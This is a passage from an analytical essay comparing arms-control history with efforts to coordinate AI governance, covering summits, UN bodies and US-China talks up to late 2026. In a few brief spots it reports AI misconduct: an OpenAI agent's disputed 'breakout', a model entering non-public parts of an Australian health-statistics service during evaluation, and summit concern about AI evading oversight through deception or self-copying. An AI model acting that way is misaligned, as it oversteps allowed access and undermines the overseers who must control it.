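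Each side watched the other mainly by satellite and used inspections to confirm what it had seen or what the other had declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists twelve kinds of inspection. Inspectors first visited every declared site, of which the Soviet Union had 70. After that, each side could make 28 short-notice visits a year: fifteen to check declared numbers or look at suspect sites, ten to check that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty allowed for its type, and three to make sure that closed bases had stayed closed. Other visits covered events such as the destruction of old weapons and the return of mobile missiles from exercises. In the first seven years, the Americans carried out 335 inspections and the Russians 243. American monitors also watched the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock,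 though months could pass without a missile to inspect.

Some of the solutions nuclear arms negotiators found would be useful for AI. They could not easily count warheads, so they counted missiles and credited each type with an agreed number of warheads, usually the most it had carried in tests. A cap on compute would also limit something inspectors can count in place of a danger they can't measure. During an inspection, the host country could cover the nose of a missile as long as inspectors could still see that it held no more warheads than permitted, so they learned little about its design. A data-centre inspection that worked this way would reveal less about how strong a rival was.

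Trust seems to have grown out of the START I inspections. In *New START*, Gottemoeller describes American teams in 1995 standing knee-deep in snow for three or four hours, arguing with their Russian escorts about procedure. Relations were formal and sometimes hostile at first but later became respectful. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the next treaty, told reporters that no dispute under START ever became an alleged violation, according to The Moscow Times (2010). The Senate was then considering the next treaty, so Gottemoeller had reason to present the record favourably. But both countries finished their cuts by the December 2001 deadline and kept to the limits for another eight years, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

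The Congressional Research Service thought the system would not have stopped a determined effort to hide some extra mobile missiles. The United States usually aimed to catch any militarily significant cheating early enough to respond. The successor treaty, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Woolf writes that this left the two countries with no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces and no negotiations to restore them.

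The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, had no inspectors. President Nixon had ended the American germ-weapons programme on his own in 1969, and governments then took about three years to agree on a ban. A year after the signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine company. Its deputy head, Ken Alibek, later defected, and in *Biohazard* he describes more than forty sites and calls the Soviet programme "the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world". In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which President Yeltsin eventually admitted, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in October 1989, sixteen years after Biopreparat began. Historians still can't say why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use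 them on, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The convention binds 189 countries and still has no independent inspection body, according to Prior (2026), *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

Inspections probably explain some of the difference in the two treaties' results, since the same two rivals were the main parties to both. But missile bases are big and visible from space, while a plant that grows germs for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The START inspections also began after the Cold War had ended. AI resembles both cases in part, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

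### Companies and scientists who held back

Two other cases involve people more like those who build AI. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would damage the ozone layer. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market. It disputed the need for controls for a decade, and when the threat of regulation faded around 1980 it stopped looking for substitutes. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, and a year later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed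 on a full phase-out in 1990, and every UN member has since joined the protocol.

DuPont probably had mixed reasons for supporting the treaty. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales. The United States had already banned them in most spray cans, and a treaty would put European competitors under the same rules as American ones. A ban would also create a market for substitutes, which big chemical companies were well placed to supply. The treaty lowered what Askell and colleagues call exposure, because a company that gave up CFCs no longer had to fear losing customers to one that didn't.

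Governments check compliance with the Montreal Protocol through annual reports of production and trade, and members may not trade CFCs with countries outside it. Scientists can also detect violations by sampling the air, a method that would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although declared production was near zero. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

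Scientists began the recombinant DNA pause without governments or inspectors. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and laboratories were competing to use the technique. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from tumour-causing and other animal viruses into them. Colleagues had first raised the alarm at a conference about a year earlier. The pause lasted seven months, until about 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, the same place Tegmark's institute chose in 2017, and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. American funders turned these into formal guidelines in 1976.

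No laboratory is known to have broken the 1974 pause on certain genetic engineering experiments. The field was small and researchers wanted to publish their results, so anyone who ignored the letter asking for the pause would have had to reveal it in print. Researchers also gave up little by waiting, because there was no industry yet; Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, opened in 1976. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause of almost the same length, but from AI developers who already had products, investors and competitors.

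### How AI compares

The agreements that held mostly combined a visible danger, few essential parties, some means of checking and a cost the parties could bear.

| Case | Danger | Essential parties | Checking | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (failed) | Plain after Hiroshima | Two | Planned, never begun | Each side's bomb programme |
| Hotline | Plain after Cuba | Two | Each side can test the line | Some cable and machines |
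| START | Plain | Two, later five | Satellites and inspections | Weapons both could spare |
| Biological Weapons Convention (broken) | Feared | Many | None | Low for the US, which had already stopped |
| Montreal Protocol | Measured over Antarctica | A few large producers | Reports and air samples | Moderate, with substitutes |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Feared | A small field | Publication | Seven months' work |

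The most useful warning for AI coordination is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Everyone could see the danger and only two countries really mattered, but the plan failed because each wanted the bomb more than an agreement. In 1974, by contrast, scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments even though nobody had been harmed. How much the parties had to give up seems to have mattered more than how frightening the danger was.

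The danger from AI is only moderately visible. The closest equivalent to the ozone hole so far is the OpenAI agent's breakout in 2026, but people still dispute its cause. The number of parties is more favourable to agreement, since only a handful of companies and two main states are involved in building the most capable systems. Use of those systems is harder to confine to a small group. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards, so anyone with a copy could become another party whose restraint matters.

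The main trouble with comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while weaponised AI is likely to be cheap and easy to hide. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, draws this contrast. Another objection is that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for predicting whether an AI system will do harm.

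The usual reply is to control the material, as the Acheson-Lilienthal group proposed in 1946. Barnett points out that a small number of factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. In that respect chips resemble enriched uranium, and tracking them might be easier than judging what an AI system can do, though whether they could be monitored reliably is a separate, technical question. The resemblance weakens with time, however. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls rapidly, by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year according to estimates Barnett cites.

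The cost of restraint is the least favourable comparison for AI. DuPont could give up 2 per cent of its sales, but advanced AI is almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments expect both wealth and military power from it, whereas warheads in silos earned no money. A limit on training could leave existing systems on sale, as Barnett's proposed regime would. The companies would then lose only the profits from their next models, but investors have paid for those models.

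The pace of AI development adds to the difficulty. In Gan's example, monitoring a pause becomes too expensive after about 19 months, whereas the START negotiators took 110 months just to reach a signature. Rivals agreed on the hotline in eight months, and the DNA scientists reached their agreement in about a year, but both agreements required little of the parties. If AI keeps its present pace, an agreement that arrives in time will probably be modest like the hotline rather than demanding like START, unless governments have done most of the negotiating before a crisis.

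### The agreements nobody remembers

All of this rests on a biased sample, because people mostly remember the agreements that rivals reached. Even the histories of the successes contain several failures. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss surprise attack but reached no conclusive results. The United States and Russia signed START II in 1993, but it never entered into force. Talks on a START III ended without an agreement in 2000. Nobody has a list of the talks that never began, so nobody can say how often rivals who share a danger agree. Rivals who failed to agree may also have had the same four advantages.

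Some famous agreements also changed less than they appear to have. Nixon had abandoned germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. By the time START expired, both arsenals were well below its limits, so in its last years it prohibited little that either government wanted to do. START's inspections are better evidence of coordination, since neither side would have opened its missile bases unless the other did too. The Montreal Protocol is stronger evidence still, because it ended a profitable trade in many countries at once. The record of treaties may also understate coordination, since a government that quietly shelves a weapon because its rival has done the same leaves no treaty to study.

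## The record of many-nation talks: summits, principles and the United Nations

Governments have produced texts on AI much faster than the START negotiators produced theirs. Since 2019 they have issued two sets of principles, four summit declarations, a treaty and several UN resolutions. None of these limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

### Principles everyone could accept

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Its 36 members and six other countries agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, and be transparent and safe, and that somebody should be accountable for it. They also agreed on advice to governments, including on research funding and skills. The principles are an OECD recommendation, which has no legal force.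 The OECD tracks what each country is doing but doesn't penalise those that do nothing.

China and Russia aren't members of the OECD, but both belong to the G20, which adopted the OECD's principles nearly word for word a month later. So within two and a half years of Asilomar, the United States and China had both agreed that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", though each government was free to decide what was unreasonable. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD and G20 principles are both shared statements on the five-step scale. The G7 went slightly further in October 2023 with a voluntary code for developers. Companies can now report to the OECD on how they follow the code, but nobody audits their reports.

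### Bletchley and Seoul

The first AI Safety Summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named misuse and loss of control as possible causes. Harari had complained in 2017 that most politicians seemed to have no opinion on AI, but by 2023 ministers from rival powers had endorsed some of the main worries of the people at Asilomar.

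The signatories promised little compared with the dangers they acknowledged. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective" policies, which might differ from country to country. They encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans in whatever way suited the context. The declaration has no provision for checking any of this, and about the only promise an outsider could test was that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Still, the declaration is about as good as any evidence that powerful governments will talk about specific dangers.

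On the second day, a smaller group discussed the testing of AI models. The UK government's record of that session, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies, but not China.

The same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reprints it with the leaders' texts. Chinese officials joined the ministers' discussions, but, as MLex (2024) reported, China was not part of the agreements.

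Of all the summit texts, the Seoul ministers' statement is the most specific about catastrophe. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. An AI system might help terrorists or other non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe if nobody takes precautions, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was softer, but it had a subject and a deadline, which puts it close to a voluntary commitment. (Sixteen AI companies made separate safety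 pledges at the same summit.)

The deadline was February 2025. The statement from the Paris summit that month contains no thresholds.

### Paris and Delhi

The statement from France's AI Action Summit, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), deals mainly with access to AI in poorer countries, open models, jobs and energy use. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but added nothing about catastrophic risk. The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Three more countries had joined within days, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025).

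The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit declaration, and at first neither explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Their objections differed. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A British spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The text contained no demanding safety rules, so the US refusal to sign was not a rejection of such rules.

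A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, the United States again joined a summit declaration, along with Britain, China and Russia. Fortune (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations when the text appeared. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published has 92: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The endorsers took note of a charter for spreading access to AI, a collection of trust and safety tools, a network of scientific institutions and several playbooks. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, which doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety".

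| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China | Uses of "risk" in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | 22 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58, later 61 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Word counts are a crude measure, and the Paris and Delhi texts are somewhat shorter than the other two, but the difference in length can't explain a fall from 22 to zero. Attention to catastrophic risk rose slightly and then collapsed as membership more than tripled. The Delhi summit took place months before the OpenAI agent's breakout. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the summit as a "decisive shift" away from "theoretical hazards".

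The hosts' priorities are part of the explanation. Rishi Sunak's government in Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted a larger share of the benefits for countries like itself. But widening the membership probably also had an effect. Most governments don't have a company that could build a dangerous AI system and worry more about having no access to AI, so Delhi addressed the subject that mattered to them. The four summits also suggest that the United States and China find it easiest to endorse the same text when it doesn't affect their policies, as at Bletchley, or hardly mentions the danger, as in Delhi.

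### A treaty with legal force

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a multilateral treaty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later, but China has not signed.

Parties to the convention must make sure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can apply the treaty's rules directly or take other suitable measures. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect national security. Parties report to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss the reports but can't fine anyone. The convention needs five ratifications to enter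 into force. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States isn't bound until it ratifies.

The Council of Europe convention is a treaty, but it does not reach the top of the five-step scale, which requires a limit and penalties for exceeding it. The convention sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become or on the compute used to train it, so a country could comply in full while its companies raced to build more capable systems. Its reporting system resembles a weak independent check, but the parties mostly have to report on how governments treat citizens.

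### Institutes and scientists

The Bletchley process produced AI safety institutes as well as declarations. These are state bodies whose staff test AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others set up their own. At Seoul, leaders agreed to link the institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

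Members have run several joint tests, in which several institutes put the same questions to the same model and compared results. They began with a published model from Meta, then examined how well models behave in different languages, and in 2025 moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. This work helps to settle how models should be tested, which would also be necessary for any agreement whose terms are verified, but it gives no institute the power to stop a release.

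The British and American institutes and the international network then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names reflected a shift in purpose towards national security, technical standards and the science of measurement. But testing continued. In May 2026 the American centre announced new agreements to evaluate unreleased models, according to the Brookings briefing and meeting summary *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

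The testing institutes are probably the clearest example in the multilateral record of governments doing something because other governments had done it. But setting up an institute is a small sacrifice compared with delaying an AI model, and the countries in the institutes' network were already on friendly terms.

China did take part in the International AI Safety Report, the other lasting product of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty countries nominate advisers. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report describes what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and where they disagree, but it recommends no policies. This makes it easier for rival governments to support, since none of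 them has to act on the findings. Time reported, however, that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

A shared assessment can influence policy even without an agreement. At a meeting that Brookings held in July 2026, participants noted that the report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law, where they guide the tracking of incidents and harms. Some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of human-level AI, but others thought recent American models and policies had already begun to change their minds.

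### The United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted, by consensus. That September, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a regular global discussion, and in August 2025 they set up both through resolution 79/325, again by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither body deals with military AI, which is a large part of what rival powers fear from each other.

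By then American policy had changed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the members of the panel, which can only write reports. Of the countries that voted, 117 were in favour, and only Paraguay and the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, were against.

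The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. The panel presented a preliminary report that its forty experts had completed in three months. They warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with what AI can do, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). (Xinhua is China's state news agency.)

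Governments responded only weakly to the warning. The three scholars read the national statements and found no agreement even on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights at all. Many speakers called for some coordination of rules, but the scholars found very little about where governments might meet to keep AI development from threatening peace or security. They thought only one theme, universal access to the technology, could produce real commitments.

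The UN's own consultations before the meeting support the same conclusion. According to Brookings, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. Most of the governments that support the UN process also have priorities other than catastrophic risk, so the UN's weakness on that issue can't be blamed on Washington alone.

The Dialogue's Geneva session put participants in contact but produced no declaration that commits them to anything. Some participants at the Brookings meeting were cautiously pleased, because they felt that the panel had widened the UN's attention from capacity-building to include safety and that governments of poorer countries had had their first real opportunity to influence the discussion. Others found the proceedings abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027,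 so the Dialogue may end before the panel's first term does.

Some of the people with the most power over AI were in Geneva that week for the first meeting of the new AI for Good Global Commission, held on 8 July. Its roughly 44 members include several heads of state, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission's chosen priority is the 2.2 billion people who still have no internet access, though a reader of the 2017 epilogue might have hoped that such a group would discuss a reckless race.

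### Rival clubs

China meanwhile led the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. The organisation is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

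Under the agreement, the members aim to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither that report nor President Xi Jinping's presentation of the organisation the next day mentioned inspections or limits on AI development. Xi did promise 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. Participants at the Brookings meeting pointed out that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and saw the launch as closer to a show than to clear commitments. That judgement may be premature for an organisation one week old. For now it offers its members a permanent place to meet and a shared statement of aims.

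The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and the minerals needed to make them. Ten new partners joined at a meeting in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there in favour of a "pro-growth approach to AI", in the briefing's words. Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks.

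Members of such clubs may well adjust their plans to suit one another, but a pact to secure more chips helps them race. Neither club includes the rival that most worries its leading member. Several people at the Brookings meeting feared that the two clubs together would make it harder to discuss AI governance as anything but a contest between two blocs.

European leaders also spent most of their time on catching up. On 13 November 2026 the heads of the EU's 27 governments met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. They heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned for years about the dangers of AI, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). The firmest figures concerned investment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of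 seven very large computing centres, with about €30 billion behind them. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation and said they would return to the subject in February 2027, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. The EU already has a binding AI law, enforced with fines, that limits some conduct and applies to foreign companies that sell there. The EU imposed that law alone, without any promise from Washington or Beijing.

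The G20 has done little on advanced AI since 2019, although it is one of the few small forums that include both the United States and China. The United States boycotted the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025, where the other leaders adopted a declaration that touched on AI. As of early December 2026, the United States was due to host the next summit in Miami.

### Do summits prepare for action or replace it?

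Defenders of the summits can point out that START took nine years. In three years, the AI summits produced a scientific report, a network of testing bodies and a common vocabulary that Chinese lawmakers use. If rivals are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, hearing the other side admit the danger in public may be useful even if nothing else follows.

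Critics answer that a summit gives leaders something to announce, which relieves the pressure to act. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that, before the Delhi declaration appeared, analysts predicted that a broad agenda and the vague promises of earlier summits would make concrete commitments unlikely. That prediction was correct. The series has no permanent staff to remind governments what they said last time, so each host has been able to start again with a new theme. This seems to be why the Seoul thresholds were not followed up.

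Nobody can know how 2024 would have gone without Bletchley, but the two views imply different outcomes, and the record doesn't quite match either. If summits prepare the ground for action, later texts should be more exact than earlier ones. They became more exact between Bletchley and Seoul, but less exact afterwards. If summits replace action, the governments that attended should have done little else, but the institutes kept testing and the scientists kept reporting after the leaders had lost interest.

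There is therefore a fairly good case that summits produce knowledge, but much less evidence that they build trust. China was absent from the safety-testing session at Bletchley, the Seoul texts and the network of institutes, and the United States voted against the UN panel. The efforts that survived the changes of summit theme had staff and regular work, which suggests that the bodies a summit founds matter more than the declaration it issues.

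Such bodies can't substitute for an understanding between the United States and China. Participants at the Brookings meeting in July 2026 doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial that September unless the two countries first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when someone misuses an AI model that anyone can download.

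## The record between the United States and China

In July 2017, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It wanted Chinese AI to match the world's best by 2020 and achieve major breakthroughs by 2025. By 2030 it wanted a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The government also called for a system to evaluate AI safety, and for joint study with other countries of problems such as "robot alienation", roughly machines that stop serving human purposes.

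The American strategy took longer to form. President Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2017 listed AI among the technologies the United States should prioritise, and described China as a challenger to American power. In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. Two years later a commission set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that the country was unprepared to compete. It also recommended that Washington declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from China and Russia.

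A country can try to lead in AI without being less careful than it would like, so neither strategy proves that the two countries were racing. But both governments had told their officials to aim for first place before the two sides had discussed the dangers with each other.

### Chips

The United States took its most consequential step on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department announced export controls on AI chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reason for such measures three weeks earlier. He said the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

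The first rules applied to a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for processing power and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, reduced the data-exchange speed and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s to train the model behind its breakthrough of early 2025. By then the Commerce Department had dropped the data-exchange test, and Nvidia had designed the H20, which is slow at calculation but has plenty of fast memory, making it better for running models than for training them.

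| Date | American decision | Best Nvidia AI chips on legal sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | A800, later H800 |
| October 2023 | Loophole closed | H20 |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | In practice, none of these |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales resume, with 15% of revenue for the US government | H20 |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales, with a 25% cut | H200, with a licence |

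The H200 has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, so in about eight months US export policy went from a near-ban to its most permissive point since 2023. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths. It also discouraged its companies from buying some of the American chips that Washington allowed.

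### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions, and the two delegations issued no joint statement. They did not meet again before Biden left office. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the stall partly on the make-up of the delegations, and want future ones to pair senior officials with technical experts. They would also keep export controls, China's main complaint in Geneva, off the agenda.

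In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time their countries had said this together. The United States, Britain and France had already taken this position in 2022, so the 2024 statement added China.

The Lima statement is good evidence that the two nuclear rivals could discuss a specific danger while on bad terms over trade and Taiwan, but it is weak evidence of restraint. Neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles, and neither offered the other any way to check its compliance. The wording would also allow an AI system to sift the radar data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, because a president with ten minutes to decide would still count as the human in control.

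### Busan and Beijing

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Geneva talks lapsed. That July, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later, China published a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai.

In October 2025 China announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Trump and Xi Jinping backed down when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises to effectively eliminate those controls and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. The United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed firms. According to Fortune (2025), Xi also named AI as a subject on which the two countries could work together,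 along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

The Busan truce fits the definition of coordination better than anything the two governments have said about AI safety. Each government suspended a restriction because the other did, and each could restore it if the other cheated. But contrary to the 2017 assumption, the truce helps both countries build AI faster, because it protects the flow of minerals and chip technology.

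Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement and that Beijing had given no date for the talks. Specialists at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) still thought that the long-term prospects were promising and that the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

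Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more open about why Washington was willing to talk. He told CNBC that he didn't think there would be any discussions if China were leading the race, and that the United States would put American best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports the interview. Chinese officials could conclude from his remarks that the United States saw the talks as a way to export its own rules.

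### Two texts of one agreement

The first official session on AI since Geneva took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, which met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

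Xi made a state visit to Washington from Wednesday to Friday of the same week. The White House published the results late on Friday, and the Chinese government published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
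| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese text doesn't use. The two versions probably still cover the same subject, since the administration applies the term to all AI. The difference over the date matters less, though Washington had not committed to meeting in November itself.

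Neither text limits any AI system, provides for inspections or requires disclosure. On the five-step scale, the dialogue counts as contact. The promise to set up a channel is a voluntary commitment, and it will be weak until the channel is staffed. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

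The United States quickly set limits on the dialogue. Kratsios, who had rejected central control of AI in remarks at the UN a year earlier, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China sounded more receptive. A spokesperson said it was willing to continue exchanges through the official dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

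It is less clear when to use the channel than it was with the Cold War "red telephone", to which some commentators compared it. An American or Soviet leader in 1963 needed no definition to know when to use the hotline, but an AI incident may look like a software fault, a crime or an attack, depending on who notices it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government had explained which incidents would qualify or what each would tell the other.

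In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have raised the questions of whether Washington had to warn Beijing, whether it had to do so within hours, before anyone knew what the model was doing, and whether Beijing would believe that no American agency was behind it.

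### What happened in November

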